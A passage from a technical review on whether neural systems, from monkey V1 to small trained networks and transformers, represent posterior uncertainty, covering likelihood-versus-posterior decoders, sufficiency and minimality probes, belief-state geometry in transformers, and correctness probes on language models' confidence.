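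A gap appears only if different evidence in the two contexts leads to the same posterior. Uninformative evidence in context A, with a ratio of 1:1, would also give a posterior of 0.50. The likelihood decoder would then return the same ratio whether the evidence behind the response was 1:1 or 4:1. If both cases were equally common, the best single ratio would be 2:1, which gives posteriors of 0.67 in context A and 0.33 in context B instead of 0.50 in both.

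Kuo and Walker checked their calculations on simulated neurons, using neural networks as decoders. With enough neurons and trials, the difference between the decoders approached the predicted gap in at least ten versions of the task at each contrast, both for ordinary Poisson neurons and for neurons with a fluctuating gain. The gap was up to about ten times larger for populations that represented the likelihood than for those that represented the posterior, because all evidence contributes to the gap under likelihood coding, but only matching pairs contribute under posterior coding.

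This makes the choice of priors important. Priors that are too similar hardly affect the posterior, while priors that are too different leave few orientations that occur in both contexts. For low-contrast gratings, two Gaussian priors with means about 30 degrees apart and standard deviations of about 20 degrees were a good compromise. Priors with heavier tails worked badly because they produced almost no matching pairs.

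The test has limits even with well-chosen priors. Both gaps depend on the responses not revealing the context in some other way. If neurons that represented the likelihood also carried some information about the cue, the posterior decoder could use it to infer the right prior, and the two decoders would perform equally well. Evidence for posterior coding would not establish sampling, since a probabilistic population code can also represent a posterior. Kuo and Walker add that a brain area might represent a mixture of likelihood and posterior, and that an animal's prior may differ from the true frequencies, in which case researchers would have to estimate the animal's prior from behaviour.

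Kuo and Walker found no existing experiment designed to make this comparison. They did apply both decoders to 169 sessions from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings from the mouse visual system. These sessions had a single, uniform prior, so the predicted gap between the decoders was zero under either theory. The average gap was 0.0024, with a standard deviation of 0.064 across sessions, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.63). The result supports neither theory, but the scatter gives a rough idea of how much data a proper test would need: about 28 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.034, and about 2,800 for a gap one tenth that size, if the scatter stayed the same.

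## Small trained networks: why a decodable posterior is not enough

Researchers who decode a posterior from a brain cannot check it against the correct one, because nobody knows exactly what the brain assumes about the world. With a small artificial network, they can read every activation, choose how the inputs are generated and calculate the correct posterior for each input. They can therefore test whether a decodable posterior shows that the network itself computes with probabilities.

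### Training on estimates alone

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, argued that ordinary networks come to represent uncertainty without being trained to. Earlier models of probabilistic population codes (PPCs) relied on hand-designed operations or training with exact posteriors. Orhan and Ma instead used generic networks with rectified linear hidden units. The inputs were simulated populations of Poisson neurons whose gain varied from trial to trial. The only feedback after each trial was the true value or category.

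The networks came close to optimal performance in tasks such as cue combination, coordinate transformation and visual search. In one test of cue combination, a network learned from just 50 examples, in which both cues had low gain or both had high gain. When tested on other combinations of gain, it gave more weight to the more reliable cue, and its error was only 10.9% above the optimum. Another task, like the monkeys' task described earlier, required a decision boundary that moved with uncertainty. A network with a fitted learning rate, trained on the same sequence of trials as a monkey, reproduced the monkey's learning curve and the changes in its decision rule during training.

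Near-optimal answers are weak evidence that a system represents uncertainty. *Signal detection theory, uncertainty, and Poisson-like population codes* (Ma, 2010) explains why by distinguishing optimal from probabilistic computation. A computation is optimal if it minimises the expected cost under the posterior, and probabilistic if it uses the uncertainty on each trial. Choosing between left and right tilts can be optimal without being probabilistic. So can coordinate transformation, because the best estimate of a sum is the sum of the best estimates, however reliable each one is. Conversely, an observer with the wrong prior can use uncertainty on every trial and still perform badly.

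### Reusing a module with a third cue

To combine cues, a network has to take into account how reliable each one is, but it only has to output an estimate. It could use the reliabilities to calculate the estimate and then discard them. The next table shows three trials with two cues and the same tuning curves as the earlier example of sound and sight.

| Trial | Sound | Sight | Posterior mean | Posterior SD |
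|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 spikes around 86° | 100 spikes around 92° | 90.8° | 1.8° |
| B | 100 spikes around 92° | 25 spikes around 86° | 90.8° | 1.8° |
| C | 5 spikes around 86° | 20 spikes around 92° | 90.8° | 4.0° |

The correct output is 90.8 degrees on all three trials. If a third cue then indicates 94 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the best estimate becomes 92.2 degrees on trials A and B but 93.4 on trial C. A hidden layer that kept only the two-cue estimate would not contain enough information to produce both answers.

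Orhan and Ma used this fact to test their networks. They trained a network on two cues, froze its hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues. The larger network performed almost optimally, although it could get information about the original two cues only through the frozen layer. It also did so when the frozen layer came from a network trained on coordinate transformation, a task that does not require the uncertainty.

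The uncertainty took different forms in different tasks. In coordinate transformation, stronger input left the average hidden activity about the same but concentrated it in fewer units. In causal inference, where the network judges whether two cues have the same source, stronger input raised the average activity. The form also depended on how the output layer read the hidden units. A search for one fixed sign of uncertainty, such as low average activity, would therefore have missed it in some of these networks.

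### The copycat objection

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, object that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer just copies the input spike counts, would pass the same transfer test. The rest of the network can learn to calculate the three-cue estimate from those counts. Crediting the hidden layer with Bayesian computation would be what they call the readout fallacy, because the decoder may be doing that computation.

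Orhan and Ma had partly anticipated this. They expected a posterior's spread to be decodable from most networks, because even a few random weighted sums of the input can preserve much of its information. If so, successfully decoding the spread tells us little about what the network learned.

Kalburge and Lengyel therefore require a representation to be both sufficient and minimal. It is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the input that affects the posterior, and minimal if it keeps no other information about the input. In the table, a sufficient representation has to distinguish trial C from trial A. A minimal one must have the same activity on trials A and B, because they lead to the same posterior. The copycat is sufficient but not minimal, because it keeps information about which sense supplied which spikes.

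More formally, let X be the input, z the quantity to estimate and r the hidden activity. The ideal representation has the smallest I(X; r) among those that satisfy

I(z; X | r) ≤ α

Here I measures information and α is the tolerance. The condition means that once r is known, the input adds almost no information about z.

Kalburge and Lengyel call a probabilistic representation "strong" if it meets both requirements. A strong representation permanently discards irrelevant details, while a weak one can keep them as long as a linear readout can extract the posterior and ignore the rest. For example, some units in a hidden layer might encode the posterior while others encode which cue was stronger. Later layers could use the posterior by giving the other units zero weight.

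### Probing for the posterior and for the input

Information is hard to measure in neural networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel trained probes on the hidden activations and used the probes' errors as a substitute. They trained a nonlinear posterior probe with 512 hidden units to output the correct posterior, divided into 209 to 300 bins, and its success indicates sufficiency. They also trained a nonlinear input probe to reconstruct the original input, and its failure indicates minimality. Finally, they used a linear posterior probe to test for the weak kind of representation and for the linear log-posterior code that PPC theory predicts.

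The researchers compared each trained network with two benchmarks, the copycat and an artificial PPC. They calculated the artificial PPC's hidden activity from the correct posterior, so it contained no other information about the input.

They used three tasks. Cue combination and coordinate transformation followed Orhan and Ma's design, with two input populations of 50 neurons each and 200 hidden units. The third task was Kalman filtering, in which a recurrent network had to track a changing quantity over 40 noisy observations. A recurrent network carries activity from one time step to the next. The amount of noise varied between trials. The ideal solution, a Kalman filter, updates its previous estimate with each observation and gives noisier observations less weight.

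| Task | Nonlinear posterior probe | Input probe | Linear posterior probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Fairly accurate | About as accurate as with the copycat | Accurate, but also with the copycat |
| Coordinate transformation | Fairly accurate | About as accurate as with the copycat | Between the copycat and the PPC |
| Kalman filtering | Less accurate than with either benchmark | Less accurate for older observations, but more accurate than with the PPC | Little sign of a linear code |

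None of the networks developed a strong probabilistic representation, and the evidence for weak ones was also poor. In coordinate transformation, the gap between the linear and nonlinear posterior probes did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks. The size of the initial weights can strongly affect what kind of representation a network learns, but *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), an earlier conference version, found the same lack of compression with three different sizes.

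The networks for cue combination behaved differently when they had to extrapolate. The researchers trained them at gains of 0.25 and 0.5 and tested them at higher ones. Early in training, the probe could decode the posterior well. The hidden layer then gradually lost information, and by the end it resembled a "mean-oracle", an imaginary system that gets the mean of every posterior right but always gives it the same width. The best fixed variance for such a system is

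σ̂² = N / Σ (1/σᵢ²)

where σᵢ² is the correct variance on trial i and N is the number of trials. If the correct standard deviation were 2 degrees on half the trials and 4 degrees on the rest, the mean-oracle would use about 2.5 degrees on all of them. It would be underconfident on the easy trials and overconfident on the hard ones, and its width could not help anyone tell them apart. The networks' estimates became only mildly worse under extrapolation, so good estimates gave no warning that the information about uncertainty had largely gone.

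### Too few units to copy the input

A hidden layer of 200 units can easily represent 100 inputs, and training did not reward discarding information, so it is unsurprising that the networks kept it. Smaller hidden layers are a more informative test, because when a network cannot store its whole input, training favors keeping only what the task requires.

In the cue combination task, Kalburge and Lengyel reduced the hidden layer in steps from 200 units to 6. By their count, four numbers are enough to specify the posterior, so 6 units should have been enough for an efficient network. But the estimates became considerably worse, and the networks lost information about uncertainty along with other details of the input.

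The recurrent networks for Kalman filtering had 13 units, because a filter that uses only the last 13 observations is almost as good as one that uses them all. The copycat for this task stored the last 13 observations. When the researchers reduced the recurrent networks to 5 units, the networks could no longer store enough observations to reconstruct the posterior. They still performed well, but they encoded uncertainty no better than the copycat.

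This result seems to contradict Orhan and Ma, who thought it evident that a network doing Kalman filtering must represent the width of its posterior, but the two studies used different versions of the task. Orhan and Ma changed the reliability of the input at every step, so the right weight for each observation kept changing, whereas Kalburge and Lengyel kept the noise constant within a trial. After a few steps of their task, an ideal filter that knew the noise would give each observation a weight of about 0.71 at the lowest noise level and 0.38 at the highest.

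A network that ignored these differences would lose little accuracy. With a fixed weight of 0.5, its typical error would be about 11% above the ideal filter's at the lowest noise level and 3% above it at the highest. The 5-unit network could have performed well with only a rough estimate of the noise. Its result is good evidence that a network can track accurately without representing uncertainty, but weaker evidence about what networks learn when a task depends strongly on doing so.

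### What a network may keep

Minimality is a hard standard to meet, even for a PPC. When Ma, Beck and colleagues added the spike counts for two cues, the summed population no longer showed which cue had supplied which spikes. It was still not minimal, because it preserved other details that don't affect the posterior. For example, with the Gaussian tuning curves used above, the posterior's mean and width stay the same if one spike moves from a neuron that prefers 86 degrees to one that prefers 66 degrees, and another moves from 86 to 106 degrees. The benchmark PPC is minimal only because the researchers built it directly from the posterior.

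A system that has more than one task may also need to keep information for later. Kalburge and Lengyel accept this and apply minimality only to a particular circuit, not to a whole brain or pathway. Early sensory areas would fail the test almost by definition, because their function is to preserve the input. A language model's residual stream also has to carry information for many possible next words, so a failure of minimality there would be weak evidence about whether the model also computes its uncertainty.

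The weak criterion allows such cases, but it is sometimes too easy to meet. In cue combination, the input neurons already form a PPC, so a linear probe can read the posterior from an exact copy of the input. The criterion is more useful when the posterior is a more complicated function of the input, as in coordinate transformation. Even then, a linear probe is evidence of learning only if it does better on the trained network than on the raw input or an untrained network.

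What can be decoded also depends on how powerful the probe is. Suppose an answer is right when two activations have the same sign and wrong otherwise. A linear probe would do no better than chance, while a nonlinear one could be perfect. Vedantam, Schwab and colleagues, in *Learning optimal representations with the decodable information bottleneck*, account for this by defining both how much a representation retains and how much it compresses relative to a chosen family of decoders.

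More powerful probes make any network look more sufficient and less minimal, which is the pattern Kalburge and Lengyel found in cue combination and coordinate transformation. They acknowledge that if only a very large probe can reconstruct the input, simpler circuits may be effectively unable to use that information. Their probes recovered much less of the input from the benchmark PPC, so they did not make every representation look like a copy. Still, experiments with probes of different sizes would show how much the result depends on probe size.

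Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, propose two criteria for a probabilistic representation, neither of which requires a system to discard anything. The code for uncertainty should be the same whatever the source of the uncertainty, such as low contrast or added noise. It should also help the system learn new tasks more efficiently than a non-probabilistic code would. They have a similar concern, that a loose definition makes every representation probabilistic because an observer can treat any activity as evidence. Requiring optimal behaviour does not solve this, because any sufficiently flexible network would qualify.

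Walker, Cotton and colleagues decoded, from monkey V1, uncertainty that varied even at a fixed contrast, but this result may not meet the requirement of a common code. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* points out that the monkey's estimate of the contrast may also have varied from trial to trial. V1 could have represented that estimate, which was then converted into uncertainty elsewhere. The requirement of efficient learning would make Orhan and Ma's transfer test stricter, because the test would then compare how many examples each hidden layer needs as well as the final performance.

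An overseer who only wants to know which answers to trust may not care whether a representation is minimal. A posterior decoded from a copycat can be perfectly accurate, but it can still mislead the overseer because it describes what the input supports, even if the network uses the input poorly. Suppose the copycat's output layer gives both cues equal weight. On trial A, it answers 89 degrees, while the decoded posterior has a mean of 90.8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.8. The answer's typical error is then about 2.5 degrees, so an overseer who took the posterior's standard deviation as the answer's margin of error would be overconfident. The overseer could avoid this by comparing the answer with the whole decoded posterior, or by training a probe on the network's actual errors.

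### Networks trained to output a distribution

A more direct solution is to train a network to output its uncertainty. Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025) did this for hearing in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*. Their main network received simulated signals from two ears and output a probability distribution over the sound's location. The distribution could have several peaks, for example one in front of the listener and one behind.

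The training data contained true locations but no labels for uncertainty. To see how a network can learn a width from such data, consider a one-dimensional Gaussian output with mean μ and variance σ². If the true value is y, the training loss is, up to a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

A small variance lowers the first term but makes each error add more to the loss. For sounds that produce an average squared error of E, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs a variance σ² equal to E.

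The researchers compared the network with people who located sounds and bet between one and five cents on each answer. People bet less on sounds that were hard to locate, such as pure tones. Across types of sound and positions, average human bets correlated at 0.94 with bets derived from the network's distributions. The network also predicted confidence for natural sounds. People bet more on ten recordings chosen because the network's uncertainty was low than on ten chosen because it was high. A similar network for pitch largely reproduced how people's bets varied between types of tone.

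For comparison, the researchers trained a standard classifier with the same architecture to choose among 504 locations. Across three experiments, its uncertainty correlated with human confidence at 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the network that output a continuous distribution. Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which they argue encourages overconfidence. The loss cannot be the whole explanation, because with enough data cross-entropy is lowest when a classifier outputs the correct posterior, and Orhan and Ma's classifiers came close to doing so. The 504-location classifier also treated neighbouring locations as unrelated categories, which could have distorted its uncertainty.

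The comparison with people tests how they rank their uncertainty, not whether they are calibrated. The researchers converted the network's uncertainty on each trial into a bet based on its rank among all trials in the experiment. In the main location task, doubling the width of all the network's distributions would not have changed the bets. High correlations are therefore compatible with *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, which reports that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is.

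An explicit distribution partly avoids the readout fallacy, because the network produces it without an outside decoder and anyone can check its calibration against known locations. But it covers only the quantity the designers chose. These networks represented each sound as coming from a single point, so they could not distinguish an uncertain location from a wide source, such as a swarm of bees. Two further experiments showed that people can make this distinction. Participants judged noise from several loudspeakers to be wider than a pure tone from one, yet they bet more on the location of the noise.

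## Transformers on tasks where the correct posterior is known

Most of the small networks described so far received the activity of simulated neurons as input, but language models receive text. Researchers can run similar tests on transformers if they control the process that generates the text. They can then calculate the correct posterior after every token and compare it with the activations.

### What replaces the stimulus and the noise

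The table shows how the parts of a neuroscience experiment correspond to those of an experiment on a transformer.

| Brain | Transformer |
|---|---|
| Stimulus, such as an orientation | Hidden value that shaped the text |
| Image | Tokens so far |
| Population response r | Residual stream vector h at one token position |
| Repeats of one stimulus | Different texts with the same hidden value |
| Posterior from a fitted model of neural noise | Posterior from the known process behind the text |

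The main mismatch is that a transformer has practically no trial-to-trial noise like the noise that defines p(r|s) for neurons. For a given hidden value z, activations vary only because many texts x are compatible with it:

p(h|z) = Σ p(x|z)

The sum covers all texts that produce the activations h. Two different texts almost always produce at least slightly different activations, so an ideal decoder could work out which text had produced h. Therefore

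p(z|h) = p(z|x)

Unlike a noisy population response, a transformer's activations can keep all the information about the input, even before training. An unrestricted decoder's success would therefore not show what the network has learned, so researchers usually use a linear decoder.

A transformer's activations are the same every time it runs on the same text, which changes how the neuroscience theories apply. A probabilistic population code depends on properties of neural noise, such as the Fano factor. In a transformer, researchers can calculate these properties only across texts, so the results depend on the choice of texts as well as on the network. Researchers can still test whether the log-posterior is linear in the activations, but noise no longer explains why it should be. A sampling code fits even less well, because it represents a distribution through activity that varies while the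 input stays the same.

Random token sampling can only partly replace neural noise. Suppose a model has learned to continue the output of two machines. One flips a fair coin each time, and the other prints all heads or all tails, with equal probability. The first token has a 50% chance of being heads for both machines, so a single draw cannot distinguish them. Ten draws in a row usually would, because they would be mixed for the first machine and identical for the second. Longer samples can therefore reveal uncertainty about a hidden value. But each drawn token becomes part of the input and changes the evidence, so sampling never gives a second, slightly different reading of the same text.

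### Belief states

Many of the experiments use a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose hidden state changes at random and which emits a token at each step. The posterior over the hidden state, given the tokens so far, is called the belief state. One example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts again. An observer who joins at an unknown point would have these beliefs about which step comes next:

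| Tokens so far | 0 | 1 | Random digit | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Three rows have the same next-token prediction but different beliefs. A network that kept only the prediction would lose information it needs a step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected transformers to represent the whole belief, even though training rewards only next-token prediction.

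"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" trains small transformers on data from two hidden Markov models (HMMs) and fits a linear regression, b ≈ Wh + c, from the residual stream activations h to the correct belief b about the HMM's hidden state. In one HMM, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, and the decoded beliefs reproduced it. The regression's error fell as training progressed. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also predicted the beliefs for the other 80%, while one fitted to shuffled beliefs did not recover the structure.

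The other HMM emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between decoded beliefs matched distances between correct beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. No single layer contained the whole belief, so the researchers had to combine all the layers.

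This readout is linear in probability. A derivation in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) suggests that this format is convenient because the probability of any continuation is a weighted sum of the entries in the belief, with fixed weights. However, the task does not require this format. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

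The three-bit process also provides some evidence that the activations don't simply copy the input, since no weighted sum of two separate bits indicates whether they differ. But the researchers did not test how much of the input the activations retained, or whether the network updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Some transformers do copy recent tokens. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state HMM. Its attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, mostly collected recent tokens. A linear probe could recover a window of eight tokens from the attention output, and the output weights nearly matched the best linear rule for predicting from that window. The network predicted well without keeping a running belief state, much like the "copycat" that Kalburge and Lengyel used as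 a benchmark.

### Correct posteriors at the output

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested whether transformers output the correct distribution. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the correct posterior is known and there are too many possible cases to memorise. In one task, each sequence reveals a new one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After 12 pairs, a new input is equally likely to have any of the 8 remaining outputs, so the correct entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The entropy of the output distribution from a transformer with 2.7 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average.

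In another task, each sequence began with a description of a new five-state HMM. The average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, the training length, and 0.029 bits over 50 steps. A network of similar size without attention was off by about 0.4 bits. Since different distributions can have the same entropy, the researchers also compared the full distributions for the 20-step sequences and found an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats.

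Copying alone could not produce these results, because some part of the network has to turn the evidence into probabilities. But accurate outputs do not show where the network does this or what format it uses. In the network for the matching task, the outputs of attention lay along a curve ordered by posterior entropy. This ordering could be an effect of position, because entropy in this task depends only on how many pairs have appeared, and the network also receives each token's position as an input.

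The HMM task allows a better test, because entropy differs between sequences at the same position. A linear probe for entropy reached an R² of 0.40 in the last layer of Mamba, an architecture that carries a compressed state forward instead of using attention. R² was 0.004 in an older recurrent network, which also predicted poorly. These probes estimate a single number, entropy, which is not linear in either probability or log-probability, so they do not show which format the networks use for the posterior itself.

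### Probability in one network, log-odds in another

Two studies examined the format more closely and reached different answers. In the main experiments of *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026), each sequence came from one of three hidden sources. In one experiment, for example, the sources were loaded dice. The researchers found that the activations were approximately

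h ≈ average + Σ β_k θ_k + effect of the current token

The task vector θ_k is the typical shift in activations after many rolls of die k. The weights β_k on these vectors closely followed the posterior, so the format is linear in probability. For example, if the posterior was 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the activations lay near the average of the three task vectors weighted by those probabilities.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the weights with random ones. The KL divergence between the network's output and the prediction implied by the new weights fell from 0.11 to 0.03, so the output depends on this part of the activations.

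The experiment also gives some evidence that the network did not keep a copy of earlier rolls. At the end of long sequences, the true die and the current token together explained more than 97% of the variance in activations, although the small remainder could still carry a lot of information. In a task with long-range bracket matching, the network did store its input, and the full sequence of brackets explained about 97% of the variance. The format also depends on the training data. When the researchers added many more dice, the networks relied increasingly on statistics such as the frequencies of past rolls, which they stored in almost perpendicular directions.

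Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, found a code based on log-odds. They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 parameters, on groups of three tokens that stood for a cause and its two effects, in random order. The cause was positive or negative with equal probability, and each effect matched it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. For a probability of 0.8, the correct inferences are:

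| Effects seen | Log-odds of a positive cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Two positive | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| One positive, one negative | 0 | 0.50 |

Attention averaged the two tokens, so opposite effects cancelled out, but two positive effects produced the same signal as one. A linear probe placed just after attention would therefore largely miss the difference between 80% and 94% confidence. The missing factor of two came mostly from layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The vector was shorter after two effects than after one, so rescaling enlarged the signal more.

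The mechanism also worked less well in contexts where the networks had never been trained to infer the cause from both effects. In those contexts, the log-odds after two matching effects were less than double the log-odds after one.

To predict the missing token, the networks had to remember which tokens had appeared, but the researchers did not test how much of the input the activations retained. Mohammadpour and Franke changed the signal directly, and predictions for the cause and the unseen effect then changed together approximately as Bayes' rule requires. For example, if the probability of a positive cause is 0.8, the probability of a positive effect should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This joint change is stronger evidence that the networks use the signal than decoding alone could provide.

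### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

All these networks trained on artificial sequences. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead hid a variable with a known posterior in ordinary English. A "teacher" model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each. At every token, Jerpelea added one of eight directions to the teacher's residual stream, which slightly changed the probabilities of the next words. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into directions that often correspond to concepts. Jerpelea chose unrelated directions whose influence on the text would be hard to notice.

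The eight directions were the states of a hidden variable and formed a ring. After each token, the variable kept its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so it stayed in each state for 20 tokens on average.

The next token depended only on the visible text and the current state. Anyone with access to the teacher can therefore calculate how probable each token is under all eight states and update the posterior:

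b_t(j) ∝ p(x_t | earlier text, state j) × Σ b_(t−1)(i) T_ij

The sum over i moves the previous belief around the ring according to the transition probabilities T_ij, and the first factor adds the evidence from the new token. Suppose the variable was certainly in state 3, and the next token is twice as probable under state 4 as under states 2 and 3. The transition gives state 4 a probability of 2.5%, and the token raises it to about 5%.

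Each token provides about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, so a typical stay of 20 tokens in one state provides 1 to 2 nats. Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes about 2.1 nats. Even this optimal observer identified the current state only 76.2% of the time.

Jerpelea then trained a "student" transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone, without any information about the states or access to the teacher's probabilities. To predict the optimal observer's posterior from the student's residual stream, Jerpelea fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights, on 4,000 new documents and tested it on another 1,000. Jerpelea ran the same test on two control students trained on different text.

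| Student | Training text | Best R² | Accuracy of the most probable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | State moves to a neighbour | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Jump control | State jumps to any other state | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Unsteered control | No added directions | Low | Above chance |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the main student's activations contained substantial information about a variable that nobody had pointed out to it. The regression gave a low R² on the unsteered control's activations for the same test documents, so it could not reconstruct the posterior from just any language model's activations.

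That result also makes simple copying a less likely explanation, but does not rule it out. The unsteered control might discard subtle features of the text that the main student learned to keep. A regression on the recent tokens, or on an untrained student's activations, would test this directly, but the study did not include one.

The jump control shows that most of the decodable information did not depend on the ring. Its training text had the same eight states, and recognising each state's influence on the words was enough for an R² of 0.41. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the main student's knowledge of which states can follow each other. The difference between the two students disappeared when the analysis used only tokens before the first change of state, where this knowledge should help little.

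The student's average activations for each state are further evidence that it had learned the ring. Jerpelea again used only tokens before the first change, because traces of the previous state could otherwise create a false ring. A circle with the states in the correct order explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than a circle with any of the other 2,519 possible orders. For both controls, the correct order ranked near the middle.

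The study used a readout that is linear in probability and did not compare it with one that is linear in log-probability. Because the readout is linear in probability, researchers could fit the regression to the true states (1 for the active state and 0 for the others), as with a distributed distributional code. With enough data, they would get the same weights as fitting to the posterior would give, so they would need the posterior only to check the result. This is useful for ordinary questions to a language model, where researchers may know which answers are right but not how probable each answer should have been.

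An R² of 0.49 does not show how well the student tracked the variable. The student had to learn the behavior of a much larger teacher, so its best estimate may differ from the optimal observer's. The regression may also miss information that the student stores nonlinearly. The study did not measure the calibration of the decoded probabilities or change the activations to see whether the student's predictions depended on them.

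### Pretrained models on artificial sequences

Language models can learn from a long prompt to predict a process they never trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six publicly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs. They fitted linear regressions from the residual stream to the correct belief state, using positions late in each sequence. The best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

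These figures are much higher than those for the planted variable, but a test for the influence of recent letters makes them less impressive. Balcells and colleagues also gave the models simpler sequences, in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. They used the activations on both kinds of sequence to try to decode the belief that the full HMM would assign to the last few letters. If the activations contained only short-range information, decoding should work equally well on both. It worked better on the real sequences for most HMMs, but the simpler sequences also gave a surprisingly high R² in three of the four families. Recent letters therefore account for much of the result, and the evidence for belief tracking is how much better decoding works on the real sequences.

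Both formats appeared in the same models. Linear probes recovered beliefs and next-token log-probabilities about equally well. When the researchers changed the belief in one layer, the log-probabilities in later layers usually changed to match, which suggests that the models convert beliefs into log-probabilities. Inserting a new belief at the last ten positions also moved the output towards the prediction that belief implied. Part of this effect could come from the next-token prediction, which is a weighted sum of the belief's entries.

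A linear readout may work only over a limited range. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2 received long lists of numbers from a normal distribution and learned to predict similar numbers. As the mean changed, its activations followed a curve, and a probe trained to separate two means became less accurate for means further from those two. Moving the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700 made the predicted numbers far too spread out along the way. A probe that measured spread along that line could make a similar error.

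The models' predictions were typically only about as good as those of an ideal predictor limited to the last few letters. Balcells and colleagues trained readouts on individual layers to match the correct next-token probabilities, and these usually came closer to those probabilities than the models' own outputs did. The activations therefore contained information that the outputs did not fully use, which may be the most interesting result for an overseer. However, the readouts had the advantage of being trained on the correct probabilities.

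A probe can also mislead by decoding information that the model does not use. Dai and colleagues compared the predictions of 12 pretrained models with those of known algorithms on 75 HMMs, and no single algorithm matched the models throughout. Interventions showed that early layers contained information about these algorithms that later computation bypassed. A probe on those layers could be accurate without describing how the model reached its prediction.

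## Language models: probes on activations compared with stated confidence

In the experiments on artificial sequences, researchers could calculate the correct posterior after every token, but nobody can do that for an ordinary question to a language model. Researchers usually know only whether the model's answer was right, so they train probes on its activations to predict this and compare the probes' predictions with the confidence the model states.

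### How a correctness probe works

As described at the start, researchers fit a logistic formula to the activations behind graded answers. They can take these activations from any layer and token position. At the last token of the question, the activations can only reflect the question. At the end of the answer, they can also reflect what the model wrote. The fitting usually minimises

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

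where p is the probe's probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with the decoder for monkey V1, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so training rewards calibration as well as ranking. But a probe has thousands of weights, so it can also fit accidents of the training data, which tends to make it overconfident on new questions.

The test has to use questions that weren't in the probe's training data, not just new answers to the training questions. Otherwise, the probe could score well by matching each question to its difficulty in the training data. Choosing the layer requires a separate validation set too, because the best of several dozen layers will score higher on the questions used to select it than on others.

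The probe returns a single number, not a distribution over answers. Suppose a model answers "Vienna", and the correct probabilities of Vienna, Graz and Linz are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An ideal probe returns 0.5, and it would also return 0.5 if the probabilities were 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01.

Two earlier methods are still common baselines. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model judge whether its own answer was correct and used the probability of a positive judgement, called P(True), as the confidence. Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed semantic entropy probes, which predict from activations how much a model's answers would differ in meaning if it answered several times. P(True) does not always work. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues tested it on a version of Qwen3-8B and measured an AUROC of 0.54 on HotpotQA, whose questions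 require combining several facts, and 0.49 on maths.

### A forecasting model that overstated its confidence

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict events in the news. A typical question was where a court hearing would take place, and most prompts included about five news articles. The model reasoned in writing, gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. The prompt explained that a scoring rule would reward accurate probabilities. Another language model graded the answers.

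The researchers' main probe used the activations of many tokens at once. Let X be a matrix with one row of activations for each of N tokens. The probe computes

C = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

where L and R are learned matrices that reduce each row to 64 numbers. Each entry of C measures how strongly two of the resulting features occur together across the text, and the probe's output is a logistic function of a weighted sum of these entries. Its name is "covariance probe", but the variation is between tokens in one text, unlike the trial-to-trial noise in the fMRI models.

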